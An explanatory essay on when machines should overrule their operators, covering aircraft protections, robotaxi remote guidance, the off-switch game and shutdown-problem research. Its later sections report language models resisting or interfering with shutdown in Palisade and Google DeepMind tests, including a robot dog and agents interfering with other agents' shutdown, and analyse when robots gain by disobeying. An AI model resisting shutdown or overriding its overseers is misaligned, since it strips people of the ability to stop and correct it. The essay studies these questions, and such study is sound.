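Guide dogs learn to obey commands, but also to refuse those that would put their handler in danger. If a blind person says "forward" at a kerb when a car is coming, a trained dog stays where it is or blocks the way. Trainers call this intelligent disobedience. The person still chooses where to go, and the dog follows the command once the danger has passed.

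In a 2015 paper, Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz described a small robot that could reject an instruction and say why. The robot checked whether it knew how to do the action, whether it was able to, whether the person was entitled to ask, and whether the action was safe. When a person told it to walk forward at the edge of a table, it refused because there was no support ahead. The person then promised to catch it, which changed the result of the safety check, and the robot walked.

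Reuth Mirsky's *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) extends the idea to AI systems that work in teams with people. She argues that most such systems are too obedient, following instructions even when that is counterproductive or unsafe. She sets out a scale of agency for AI teammates, shows what disobedience could look like at different levels, and proposes some first boundaries for it. The paper works from examples and does not measure whether teams do better with a disobedient member.

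The comparison with guide dogs supports this view less than it may seem to. A dog that refuses to cross a road usually leaves its owner safe on the pavement, able to listen, ask someone, or choose another route. MCAS, by contrast, moved the aircraft, and the crew had to undo the movement while flying. A machine that only declines to act gives its operator more time to find out who is right, provided that staying put is safe, which it wouldn't be on a level crossing.

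Briggs and Scheutz's robot also gave a reason that the person could answer, which makes it easier to tell a correct refusal from a mistaken one.

### Robotaxis that take advice

In some robotaxis, the person advises and the machine decides, which reverses the usual arrangement. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, employs remote staff called fleet response agents. In a 2024 post called *Fleet response*, Waymo compares their role to phoning a friend. In a confusing situation, the car's software can send a question to an agent, who sees what the cameras show. The agent may answer that a lane is closed, ask the car to use a particular lane, or in the hardest cases propose a path. The software then weighs the answer against its own sensor readings and remains in control of the driving.

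Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, repeated the point to a US Senate committee in February 2026, saying that the staff give guidance and do not drive the cars remotely. Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, describes its own "TeleGuidance" in similar terms.

There are good reasons for a remote human agent to advise the car rather than steer it. Video and commands take time to travel, so a remote person steering at speed would be reacting to a road that had already changed. The connection can also drop. The car's sensors cover every direction at once, while the agent sees only a few camera images. But the agent is better at working out what an unusual scene means, such as whether a man waving in the road is directing traffic, so the car still benefits from the agent's advice.

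It also means that no person involved in the trip makes the final decision about how the car moves. A passenger can ask the car to pull over, but the software chooses where. If an agent sees a danger that the sensors have missed, the software may disregard the agent's advice. Waymo's statements describe how authority is divided, but not how often the software rejects a suggestion or how often it is right to do so. Both figures would be needed to judge the arrangement.

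Waiting for human advice can also cause problems. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo explained afterwards, in *Autonomously navigating the real world*, that its cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from an agent. So many cars sent requests at once that replies were slow, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. The cars were allowed to proceed on their own, but their cautious software made them depend on agents who were busy with other cars.

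### Protecting the operator and protecting others

Overruling people for their own good needs a different justification from overruling them for the sake of others. An adult who understands a risk can usually choose to take it, so a machine that prevents this is paternalistic. This objection mostly doesn't apply to Auto GCAS. An unconscious pilot isn't making a choice, and a disoriented one wants to survive but is wrong about where the ground is. A pilot who means to fly lower can cancel the recovery.

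The reason for overruling a driver is stronger when the driver is about to hit a pedestrian, because the pedestrian has not accepted the risk, even if the driver has. But in MITRE's study, emergency braking designed to detect pedestrians reduced crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles by only 9%, compared with 49% for running into another car.

Most systems protect both the operator and other people. The U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) mentions innocent people on the ground as well as pilots, and an airliner's envelope protection is at least as much for the passengers as for the crew. Passengers can't judge the pilot's decisions or leave, which is a reason for stricter limits on an airliner than on a private aircraft with only its owner on board.

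Yet existing limits do little to stop an operator who means harm. In 2015 the co-pilot of a Germanwings Airbus A320 locked the captain out of the cockpit and set the autopilot to descend into the Alps, killing all 150 people on board. Envelope protection did not intervene because the aircraft's speed and angle stayed within permitted limits. A ground-avoidance system like the F-16's might have pulled the aircraft up, but only if the co-pilot could not have cancelled it. A cancel switch lets a crew override a mistaken system, but it also lets a pilot who means harm turn off the passengers' protection.

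The machine can also endanger other people, as when a car mistakes a shadow for an obstacle and brakes in front of the traffic behind it. Anyone who would overrule the laboratory technician to protect the people in the corridor has to be fairly sure that there is gas, because if there isn't, all the harm falls on the technician.

### The arbiter can also be wrong

Software that decides whether to follow the person or the machine is another controller, with its own sensors and estimates, and it can make mistakes. Adding a second program to check the first doesn't solve this, because the second can make mistakes too.

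Curran and colleagues could reply that every design needs some way to settle conflicts between the pilot and the machine. A rule that the pilot always wins settles them regardless of the evidence. An arbiter that is right more often than that rule is an improvement, even though it sometimes fails.

How much a check improves safety depends on whether it fails independently of the controller it checks. Suppose a controller acts on a false reading once in 1,000 flights, and the check misses one such case in 100. If the failures are independent, a false action gets through once in 100,000 flights. But if something that makes both fail, such as ice on several sensors, occurs once in 10,000 flights, false actions get through about once in 9,000. A check that caught more of the independent errors would hardly lower that rate. The arbiter of Curran and colleagues reduces this risk by estimating the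 angle of attack in two different ways, though some of the data still come from the same aircraft's sensors. It also tends to err by not acting, so its mistakes would more often leave the crew without a protection than make the machine act against them.

Work on bringing ground-collision avoidance to small civilian aircraft takes a similar approach. In *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Certification Roadmap*, a report that the FAA sponsored but has not adopted as policy, LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024) put the principle "Do No Harm" first, not interfering with normal flying second, and preventing collisions last. They accept that every such safety system has some chance of causing harm, and want regulators to weigh that chance against the deaths the system would prevent.

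The trial by LeClair and colleagues gives some support to both sides. Over 53 flights, the experimental system rarely intervened needlessly, and it avoided the ground when the pilots recreated real accidents. But the team also found critical deficiencies in its software, so they require a manual disconnect that gives the pilot control immediately.

A disconnect does not restore predictability. Under a fixed rule, whether it favors the pilot or the machine, a pilot can learn in advance who will win. With an arbiter, the answer depends on calculations the pilot cannot see, and it may change during the flight. This is the opposite of the predictable automation Billings wanted. A crew that feels the nose drop would have only a few seconds to work out whether MCAS was mistaken or the arbiter had determined that they were.

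## The view that the machine should accept correction because it may be wrong

Some AI researchers want machines to let people stop them because the machine may be wrong, and a person's attempt to stop it is evidence that it is. This reason has little to do with anyone's rank or legal responsibility. One way to make a machine corrigible is to design it to weigh such attempts as evidence. It would then accept correction because doing so leads to better results, as long as the person is right often enough.

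The argument can be stated mathematically, which makes it easier to see when it holds. It concerns machines that estimate what people want, and MCAS was not one of them.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, describe a game between a person and a robot. The robot's goal is to do whatever is best for the person, but it is uncertain what that is. It is considering one action and has three options:

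1. It acts at once and gives the person no chance to stop it.
2. It switches itself off, which is worth 0.
3. It waits, and the person either allows the action or switches the robot off.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) restates the game so that it begins with a random draw of the action's value. The person knows this value, while the robot has only a probability for each possible value.

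Suppose the robot estimates a 0.7 probability that the action is worth +10 to the person and a 0.3 probability that it is worth −20. Acting is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 on average, which is better than switching off. If the robot waits, a person who always chooses correctly will allow the good action and stop the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 on average. The robot does best by waiting, even though the action is probably good.

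Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, for any set of values, waiting for the person's decision is never worse than the robot's other options if the person always chooses correctly. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad.

### When the person makes mistakes

Now suppose the person makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

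0.7 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.3 × 20 × *e* = 7 − 13*e*.

Acting is still worth 1, so waiting is better until *e* reaches 6/13 (about 0.46), where the person is hardly more reliable than a coin toss.

This tolerance shrinks quickly as the robot becomes more confident, as the table shows for the same two values, +10 and −20.

| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting | Error rate above which acting is better |
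|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 | 7 − 13*e* | 46% |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | 9.5 − 10.5*e* | 9.5% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1*e* | 2% |
| 1 | 10 | 10 − 10*e* | 0% |

A robot that is certain what it should do has no reason to defer to a person who ever makes mistakes. Ignoring the person is sometimes sensible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear and the toddler is unlikely to know when to stop it, so showing the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

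The calculation uses the robot's own confidence, whether or not that confidence is justified. Suppose the robot puts the probability at 0.95 when the evidence supports only 0.7, and the person errs 20% of the time. The robot acts without waiting for the person, because 20% is above its limit of 9.5%. Its overconfidence leads it to ignore the person even though waiting would have been worth 7 − 13 × 0.2 = 4.4 and acting is really worth only 1.

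My example assumes that mistakes are equally likely whatever the stakes.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume instead that people err mostly when little depends on the choice. In their formula, the person allows an action of value *U* with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−*U*/β)), where a larger β means more mistakes. With β = 10, the person would wrongly stop the good action 27% of the time and wrongly allow the bad one 12% of the time. Waiting would then be worth about 4.4 at the original probabilities.

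They also work out the advantage of waiting when the robot's uncertainty about the value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². Compared with the better of the other two options, waiting gains

σ² × *S* − |μ| × *C*,

where *S* is the average rate at which the person becomes more willing to allow the action as its value rises, and *C* is the probability that the person goes against the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if lightning, rather than a person, tripped the switch. If the switch tripped at random half the time in the first example, waiting would be worth 0.5, which is less than acting. The robot therefore has a reason to leave its switch alone only if the person's choices depend on whether the action is good.

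A designer could try to make a robot always wait by making it very uncertain, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find in simulations that a robot is less useful when it is more uncertain than the evidence warrants. The loss is greater when the robot has more actions to choose from.

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) adds a step in which the person communicates a preference and the robot uses a learned model to estimate how much the person values its action. If the person makes mistakes, the robot leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. The paper concludes that designers should not build such systems on models that don't account for uncertainty.

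### A pilot's command as evidence

MCAS did not estimate how likely its sensor reading was to be wrong, so a pilot's correction had no lasting effect on it. A controller that treated the pilot's commands as evidence would have become less confident in the reading with each correction.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that such a controller initially assigns a 99.9% probability to a high reading being true, and that pilots trim against 95% of false interventions and 10% of correct ones. Each time the pilots trim against it, the odds that the reading is true fall by a factor of 9.5. The probability would be about 54% after three corrections and 11% after four. MCAS acted more than 20 times on Lion Air flight 610.

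This calculation gives the later corrections too much weight. A crew that mistakes a real stall for a false alarm will probably make the same mistake again a few seconds later, so repeated corrections from one crew are not independent, although the first is still evidence.

Deferring can also go wrong. The operators at Three Mile Island were probably right most of the time, so a machine that judged them by their usual record would have let them turn down the pumps. In the game, whether the machine should defer depends on the person's error rate in the situation at hand, which may be hard for a machine to estimate.

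The game also leaves out any loss from waiting. If waiting reduces the payoff by *c*, it is worth 7 − 13*e* − *c* in the first example, so once *c* exceeds 6, acting is better even if the person never errs. The F-16's ground-avoidance system handles an extreme case, in which the aircraft would crash if the system waited for an unconscious pilot to decide.

### The price of obedience

A robot that always obeys can do no better than its orders. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies whether a robot that sometimes disobeys would serve people better.

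In the model, a person orders the robot to take one of several actions in each round. The value of an action depends on its features and the weight the person gives each one. The person knows these weights but sometimes gives an order that doesn't match them. The robot infers the weights from the orders and takes the action it estimates to be best, even if the person ordered a different one.

If the robot's model of the person is correct, the best such robot does at least as well on average as an obedient one in every round. If the person makes mistakes, the robot also gains something by disobeying. With a more error-prone person, this gain takes longer to appear, because mistaken orders are poor evidence of what someone wants, but it is eventually larger. In the simulations, which used ten actions and ten features, the robot became less obedient as it learned, until it followed only the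 orders that were already the best choice.

For an operator, that means a robot that obeyed reliably at first may later stop doing so, even though nothing has gone wrong.

The results change when the robot's model is wrong. If the model lacks some of the features the person cares about, the robot is less obedient than it should be and can do worse than one that obeys blindly. If the model includes irrelevant extra features, the robot is more obedient than it would be with the correct model, but it still does better than one that obeys blindly.

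The laboratory door could fail because its controller's model lacks a relevant feature. Suppose the controller inferred what people want from their commands, but its model covered only the gas and the people in the corridor. While the sensor read high, opening the door could never score higher in this model than keeping it closed. The controller would treat the technician's command as a mistake however often she pressed "open", because it could not represent her being trapped inside.

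Milli and colleagues propose a way to detect such gaps. The robot obeys every order for an initial period (ten orders in their simulation). It estimates the person's weights from each order alone and checks whether it would have obeyed that order based on the estimate. With the estimation method they recommend, it should almost always have obeyed. If it would often have disobeyed, its model is probably missing something, so it keeps obeying. In the simulation, this check helped robots whose models were missing features and did not harm those with complete models.

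The paper concludes that robots should eventually decide intelligently when to follow orders, but that for now designers should make them err on the side of obedience. This is cautious, given that its main theorem favours disobedience, but it seems right for machines that can hurt people. Most of the analysis treats rounds as independent, so a wrong decision in one does not affect the next. But an aircraft that loses altitude because of a wrong decision starts the next round closer to the ground.

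### When the machine knows something the person does not

In the off-switch game, the person knows everything that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and finds that the robot may then do better by sometimes bypassing the person, even if the person is perfectly rational and both want the same thing.

Their example is an AI assistant that helps someone delete files. The person's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only the person knows which. The assistant has code that works on only one version, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. The table gives the value of running the code, and not running it is worth 0.

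| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the person must decide without knowing which code the assistant has. On version 1.0, running the code is worth −1 on average, so the person stops it. On version 2.0 it is worth +2, so the person allows it. Always waiting is therefore worth 1 on average.

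The assistant does better if it runs the older code right away and asks first only when it has the newer code. The person then knows that any request concerns the newer code, and allows it only on version 2.0. The average value is (3 − 1 + 0 + 5) / 4, or 1.75. The gain comes from cases where the person would have stopped code that worked.

The assistant would not need to bypass anyone if it could tell the person which code it had. The person would then run the code only when it matched the computer, and the average value would be (3 + 5) / 4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if either side can pass on everything it has observed, the other can make all the decisions without loss. A gas display inside the laboratory would pass the reading on to the technician, who could weigh it against her memory of last week's false alarm.

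Giving the person more information, or letting the person and the machine exchange limited messages, never lowers the value they can achieve together, but it can make the machine defer to the person less often. Garber and colleagues construct cases in which this happens under the best strategy.

The game assumes that both players know how their observations relate to the true situation. A failed vane breaks this assumption, because the controller relies on a reading that no longer reflects the angle of attack. The controller could then have the same reason as the assistant with the older code to bypass the person, but it would be wrong.

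### Agents that prefer to keep running

The robot in the off-switch game has the person's interests as its goal. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) considers a wider class of agents. He proves that, under certain conditions, an agent that prefers its shutdown button to stay unpressed will try to prevent anyone from pressing it, and an agent that prefers to be shut down will try to get it pressed. He argues that agents discriminating enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences. A more patient agent will give up more now to influence the button later.

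In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) replies that the first of these results leaves out the request to shut down. A request is a sign that carrying on may be harmful, so it can change what the agent expects to happen. An agent that respects human preferences also has a direct reason to comply. Thorstad compares this to his dog, which would rather eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when asked.

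His reply uses much the same reasoning as the off-switch game, and it depends on the agent giving some weight to what people want. He does not prove that future agents will give it weight, but he says anyone who expects them to resist a shutdown in a catastrophe has to argue that they won't.

Another approach is to train agents to have no preference about how long they run. Thorstad describes an experiment by Cullen and colleagues in which simple agents collected coins on a grid and could prolong the game by pressing a button. After training, they collected nearly as many coins as possible in whatever time they had, but did not favour longer games. Thorstad objects that this indifference can make an agent much less useful, because it will pass up a longer game no matter how many more coins it could collect.

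### Learning the wrong lesson from a stop

A machine that learns by trial and error may change its behaviour because people interrupt it. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in boxes from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, the operator shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. If the robot treats these interruptions as part of the task, the average reward for outdoor work falls to about 0.5, below the 0.6 for sorting indoors, so the robot has a reason to stay inside. In other cases, a robot might learn to prevent the interruptions.

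Orseau and Armstrong call a learner safely interruptible if it ends up behaving as though nobody would ever interrupt it again. Some learning methods, such as Q-learning, already have this property. Q-learning rates an action by the best the agent could do next, so a forced stop doesn't lower the rating. A similar method, Sarsa, uses what the agent did next, even if the operator forced it, so it needs a small change to become safely interruptible.

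The proof has a drawback for physical machines. Because the learner has to keep exploring, the stop button may not always work early in training, though the probability that it works rises towards 1. With a heavy robot, that could endanger anyone standing nearby.

In the off-switch game, the robot treats a stop as evidence about what the person wants, but a safely interruptible robot learns nothing from it. If an operator stops such a robot in a warehouse and brings it in from the rain, it will go out in the rain again, and the operator will have to fetch it each time. That is better than a robot that never goes outside, but the operator would presumably prefer one that learned to avoid the rain.

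### A robot dog with a shutdown button

Unlike the robot in the off-switch game, a language model that controls a robot doesn't calculate the value of waiting, so researchers have to test how it responds when someone tries to stop it. In Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* (2026), a language model had to patrol a room using a robot dog. Pressing a large button in the room, labelled "DOG SHUTDOWN", would shut the robot down at its next action.

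When the model saw a person press the button, it interfered with the shutdown in 3 of 10 trials with the physical robot and 52 of 100 in simulation. Explicit instructions to allow shutdown made interference less common but did not eliminate it in simulation.

Ten trials are too few to give a useful rate. The 95% confidence interval for 3 out of 10 is about 7% to 65%, compared with about 42% to 62% for the simulated trials. The physical robot may have been no more obedient than the simulated one. If its true rate were also 52%, about one in seven sets of ten trials would contain three or fewer cases.

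Three cases are enough to show that this behaviour can occur on a real robot and was not extremely rare in this set-up. They can't show how often it would happen with another model, task or robot. The test also depended on a stop that the model could interfere with. A stop path outside the controller would avoid this problem.

### Self-preservation or unclear instructions

Palisade had earlier tested language models without a robot. The models solved a series of maths problems and learned partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. According to Thorstad, the study covered 13 models, and the three most capable (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When instructed to comply, o3 resisted in 2% of runs and GPT-5 in 0%, but Grok 4 still resisted in 72%. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over every other instruction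 reduced its rate to 2%.

A team at Google DeepMind suspected that it was unclear which instruction took priority, since the user had told the models both to finish the problems and to allow a shutdown. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, the team repeated the test with its own model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The team counted any response other than immediate compliance as a failure, so its figures are not directly comparable with Palisade's.

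Gemini complied with a shutdown message in 7% of 1,000 runs when its instructions did not mention shutdown. This rose to 84% when the instructions said in advance that it must allow a shutdown. In the runs where it still failed to comply, its written reasoning was about finishing the task or saving its progress. In 89% of those runs, the reasoning also covered whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge.

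The team then stated explicitly that shutdown took priority over the task and explained how to comply. Gemini complied in all 1,000 runs. It did so again when the message added that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer model. The same wording worked for o3 and for o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model. All three models also complied when the shutdown came after they had finished the task.

Google DeepMind has an interest in showing that its model is safe, but an independent test gives its finding some support. A participant in a one-week project run by BlueDot repeated the test on o4-mini, using Palisade's code and its less strict measure. When told to allow shutdown, the model still interfered in about 15% of 100 runs, compared with 23.4% in Palisade's larger sample. It did not interfere in any of another 100 runs that used wording based on Google DeepMind's.

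These results are good evidence against a strong drive for self-preservation in these 2025 models, but they don't remove the concern behind the tests. A commenter on the Google DeepMind post argued that a model that avoids shutdown to finish a task is reasoning in exactly the way that worries people, even if a clear instruction can outweigh that reasoning. One of the investigators replied that the behavior requires only that the model try to do the specific task it was given, and isn't evidence of a general tendency to preserve itself.

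A robot that keeps going to finish its patrol is as hard for the operator to stop as one that "wants" to survive. The explanation matters more to the people who have to fix the problem. If the cause is ambiguity, clearer instructions help, but unlike an ordinary emergency stop, they depend on wording, and someone has to write them for every situation the robot might meet. Google DeepMind acknowledges that this is difficult and does not claim that its own wording would work everywhere.

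Other AI systems can also complicate a shutdown. Financial Express' *AI 'kill switch' explained* reports on a September 2026 study of 17 models that tested whether one AI agent would interfere with the shutdown of another. This happened in 38.3% of runs with several agents, compared with 8.4% of control runs. The tests took place in controlled environments, so they don't show that current systems would do this in practice, but they suggest that testing each robot in a warehouse separately might miss this kind of interference.

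As with the F-16's test recoveries, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3% after 100 runs without a failure, or 0.3% after 1,000. To show with the same confidence that a model ignores fewer than one stop command in 10,000, researchers would need about 30,000 runs without a failure. The result would apply only to that model, with the same instructions and the same kind of task.

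## Can the machine tell when its own sensors mislead it?

Overruling an operator does good only if the danger is real. People who favour overruling tend to cite cases where it was, such as the emergency pumps at Three Mile Island, while people who want the operator to have the last word tend to cite MCAS, which acted on false readings from a single vane. They therefore disagree partly about the facts of how often a protective function is wrong and whether it can detect its own errors. These facts also matter to those who want machines to treat an operator's objection as evidence, because an objection should count for more when the sensors are less reliable.

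The laboratory door is simple enough to work this out in numbers, though the numbers are invented.

### How much one alarm proves

Suppose gas is present in one of every 10,000 checks. The sensor detects it 99% of the time when it is present, and reads falsely high once in 1,000 checks when it is not. In a million checks, gas is present 100 times and the sensor detects it 99 times, but it also gives about 1,000 false alarms. Only 99 of about 1,100 alarms are real, so when the door seals, the probability of gas is about 9%.

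Bayes' rule gives the same answer and works for any figures:

odds of gas after the alarm = odds before × (detection rate ÷ false alarm rate).

Before the alarm, the odds of gas are 1 to 9,999, and the alarm multiplies them by 0.99 ÷ 0.001 = 990. That is strong evidence, but gas was so unlikely to begin with that a false reading is still more likely. If gas were present in one check out of 100, the same alarm would be correct 91% of the time.

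Protective functions mostly guard against rare dangers, so even a sensor that is right in 99.9% of checks can give mostly false alarms. The door's controller has no figure for how rare the danger is.

### Sensors that vote

A common remedy is to fit several sensors and compare their readings. *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (Daniels, 2026) describes a version of this for flight computers, in which three channels do the same calculation and a voter picks the output. If one channel fails, the other two outvote it.

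The door could be set to seal only when two sensors both read high. If their errors are independent, both read falsely high about once in a million checks, and gas is present in about 99% of alarms. But the door fails to seal for two leaks in 100 instead of one, because either sensor can block the alarm. With three sensors, and a rule that at least two must read high, the door misses hardly any leaks.

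Now suppose that a tenth of each sensor's false readings come from something that sets off all the sensors at once, such as a cleaning solvent. This is called a common-cause failure, and it removes most of the benefit.

| The door seals when | Leaks caught out of 100 | Probability of gas if errors are independent | Probability of gas if a tenth of false readings share a cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor reads high | 99 | 9% | 9% |
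| Both of two read high | 98 | 99% | 49% |
| Two of three read high | Nearly 100 | 97% | 49% |

The third sensor doesn't protect against false readings caused by the solvent. Even if only one false reading in 100 had a shared cause, the probability with two sensors would drop from 99% to 90%. Adding sensors of the same make therefore soon stops helping, and a different kind of sensor that doesn't react to the solvent would help more.

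Reading the same sensor again helps only with brief glitches, not with a lasting fault like that of the vanes on the MAX.

### The technician as another sensor

The technician's command is also evidence about the gas. Suppose people in her position insist there is no gas 90% of the time when there is none, and 20% of the time when there is some. Her objection then multiplies the odds of gas by 0.2 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.22. With one sensor, the probability of gas falls from 9% to about 2%.

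With two independent sensors, the same objection from the operator lowers the probability only from 99% to 96%. A controller that weighed evidence this way would defer to the operator in some designs but not in others, even though she is equally reliable in all of them.

If she could have objected and didn't, the odds rise by a factor of 8 (80% ÷ 10%), and the probability with one sensor rises from 9% to 44%. But she may be silent because she has fainted or can't reach the button, so the controller would need to verify that she was able to object.

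The calculation also assumes that her judgement doesn't depend on the same sensor's reading. The figures of 90% and 20% would have to come from records of past alarms, which a new machine does not have.

### When overruling pays

A probability alone doesn't settle whether the door should stay shut, because the two possible errors can differ in cost. Let *p* be the probability of gas after all the evidence, including the technician's objection. Let *F* be the harm of sealing the door needlessly, and *B* the harm that sealing prevents if there is gas, minus any harm that it does. Overruling her pays on average if

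*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *F*.

In other words, *B* must be more than (1 − *p*) ÷ *p* times as large as *F*. The table gives this ratio for the three kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | Probability of gas before she objects | Probability after she objects | *B* must be at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 9% | 2% | 45 × *F* |
| Two sensors, a tenth of false readings shared | 49% | 18% | 5 × *F* |
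| Two independent sensors | 99% | 96% | 0.05 × *F* |

A low probability can therefore justify overruling if the harm would be bad enough. The people in the corridor might reasonably want the door shut even at a probability of 2% if the gas could kill all of them and a needless closure would only delay the technician by a few minutes.

But when the alarm is real, the door also traps her with the gas. Suppose needless sealing does 1 unit of harm, gas in the corridor would do 60, and shutting her in adds 20 to her harm. Then *B* is 60 − 20 = 40, which is less than 45, so with one sensor the door should open. If the designers had left her out of the calculation, as the door's controller does, they would have used 60 and kept the door shut.

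### Lufthansa 2904: working sensors, wrong inference

The wet-runway landing that Leveson and Thomas use as an example closely resembles that of Lufthansa flight 2904, an Airbus A320 that landed at Warsaw in heavy rain on 14 September 1993. According to the Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994), the right wheels touched down 770 metres along the runway and the left wheels nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. The thrust reversers could open only if the aircraft's weight was compressing the shock absorbers on both sides. The spoilers, wing panels that reduce lift, could extend only under the same condition or if the wheels on both sides were turning faster than 72 knots. The pilot tried the wheel brakes right after the first contact, but they did not start working until about four seconds after the left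 wheels touched down. The aircraft ran off the end of the 2,800-metre runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment, and two people died.

This could happen without any sensor failing. The left wheels really did carry too little weight, but under the software's rule, that meant the aircraft had not landed. The rule required agreement from both sides to keep reversers from opening in flight, as one did before a Lauda Air Boeing 767 crashed in 1991. It also meant that either side could block the braking, just as either gas sensor can block the alarm. The conditions did not include the pilot's use of the brakes, although pilots have little reason to brake in the air.

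The logic was one of several causes. The official statement, which Aviation Safety Network quotes, puts the crew's decisions first and says that design features "also affected" their actions. The aircraft landed fast and with a tailwind. The copy of the report on the University of Bielefeld's website (1996) adds that the tyres were worn and the aircraft aquaplaned at the end of the runway. Researchers there later argued that the body of the report mentions causal factors missing from its list of causes.

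### Qantas 72: one bad source among three

On 7 October 2008 an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth as Qantas flight 72 twice pitched its nose down by itself. The first nose-down command lasted less than two seconds but threw almost everyone who wasn't wearing a seat belt against the ceiling. At least 119 people were injured, 12 of them seriously, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's report *In-flight upset* (2011). Only one of the aircraft's three units supplying the angle of attack was faulty. It sent short bursts of false data, probably because its processor sometimes attached the label of one measurement to the value of another. The unit marked the false angles as valid, so the crew got no fault message about them.

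The flight computers compared all three values and normally used the average of the first two. If one of these differed greatly from the others, the computers ignored it and used a remembered value for 1.2 seconds. This worked for a single spike, but a false value could get through when a unit sent several spikes 1.2 seconds apart.

The aircraft acted on false data from one source, even though the other two were correct, because of how its software handled disagreement over time. If the computers had always used the middle of the three values, a single false value could not have affected them much. The ATSB notes that Airbus's reviews, safety assessment and tests had all missed the flaw. Only one such event occurred in over 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340, and Airbus has since redesigned the algorithm.

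### Lufthansa 1829: two frozen sensors outvote a working one

On 5 November 2014, Lufthansa flight 1829, an Airbus A321, took off from Bilbao with 109 people on board. During the climb, two of its three angle-of-attack sensors froze at 4.2° and 4.6°, according to the *Interim Report* (2015) of the BFU, Germany's accident investigation bureau. These readings were at first too low to trigger the aircraft's stall protection, but the threshold falls as the aircraft nears the speed of sound, and it dropped below the frozen readings as the aircraft accelerated. When the co-pilot disconnected the autopilot, the protection lowered the nose, and the aircraft was soon descending at about 4,000 feet per minute. The co-pilot pulled the stick up to three-quarters of the way back, then the captain took over and pulled it all the way, which stopped the descent after about a minute.

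Sixty-two seconds after the autopilot was off, the computers rejected the third sensor because it disagreed with the other two, although it was the only one still working. This is the worst case for voting, because a shared cause makes most of the sensors wrong in the same way and the vote then discards the correct reading.

The crew had to keep pulling on the stick for most of the next hour. They checked that the airspeed was right by comparing pitch and engine power with the values in their handbook. Technicians on the ground, who had received the angle-of-attack values by data link, suggested that two sensors might have frozen. The crew switched off one of the units that processed the readings. This disabled the protection, and the aircraft flew normally again.

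Software could have detected this too. The angle of attack changes when an aircraft turns, accelerates or levels off, so a sensor that gives the same value throughout is suspicious. During the investigation, the BFU received analyses that searched past flight data for such constant readings. But such a check has to allow for calm flight, when a working sensor may hardly move.

Airbus warned crews that if two or three sensors froze at the same angle, even pulling the stick all the way back might not stop the nose from falling. In that case, it told them to switch off two of the three air data units. A later US Department of Transportation rule required airlines to replace certain sensors.

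Frozen sensors can also keep a protection from acting. The Flight Safety Foundation reported that on an A320 near Perpignan in 2008, water left over from rinsing the aircraft had entered two angle-of-attack sensors and frozen in flight. The readings stayed too low to trigger the stall protection, which the crew was about to test. The aircraft stalled and all seven people on board died.

### The A320 recall of November 2025

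A more recent case probably began in a computer, not a sensor. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 cruising at 35,000 feet suddenly lowered its nose. It lost only about 100 feet, but 22 people had minor injuries, according to the investigation record on the unofficial site NTSB Reports (2025). The French BEA's notice, *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, reports that the event lasted four to five seconds and probably happened while one flight computer was taking over from another.

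In November Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation might corrupt data needed by the flight controls. Fortune's *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident* (2025) reported that about 6,000 aircraft potentially needed a fix. A high-energy particle can change a 0 to a 1 in a computer's memory or processor. The Belgian space-weather centre SIDC, in *Single Event Upset*, considers a cosmic ray a more likely cause of the incident than the Sun, because no burst of solar particles was under way that day.

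The cause is still uncertain. The European aviation safety agency's July order, *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), calls a malfunction of the computer only a "possible contributing factor". Airlines fixed most of the aircraft by reverting to an earlier version of the software. Daniels guesses that the newer version added a function that the other channels did not cross-check. On an earlier Airbus system, he and his colleagues stored three copies of all critical data so the software could detect and repair a corrupted copy.

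If the computer was at fault, comparing the angle-of-attack sensors would not have helped, because their readings could all have been correct. A machine can check its sensors thoroughly and still act on a false value that arises later in the loop.

### What changes when a machine learns to see

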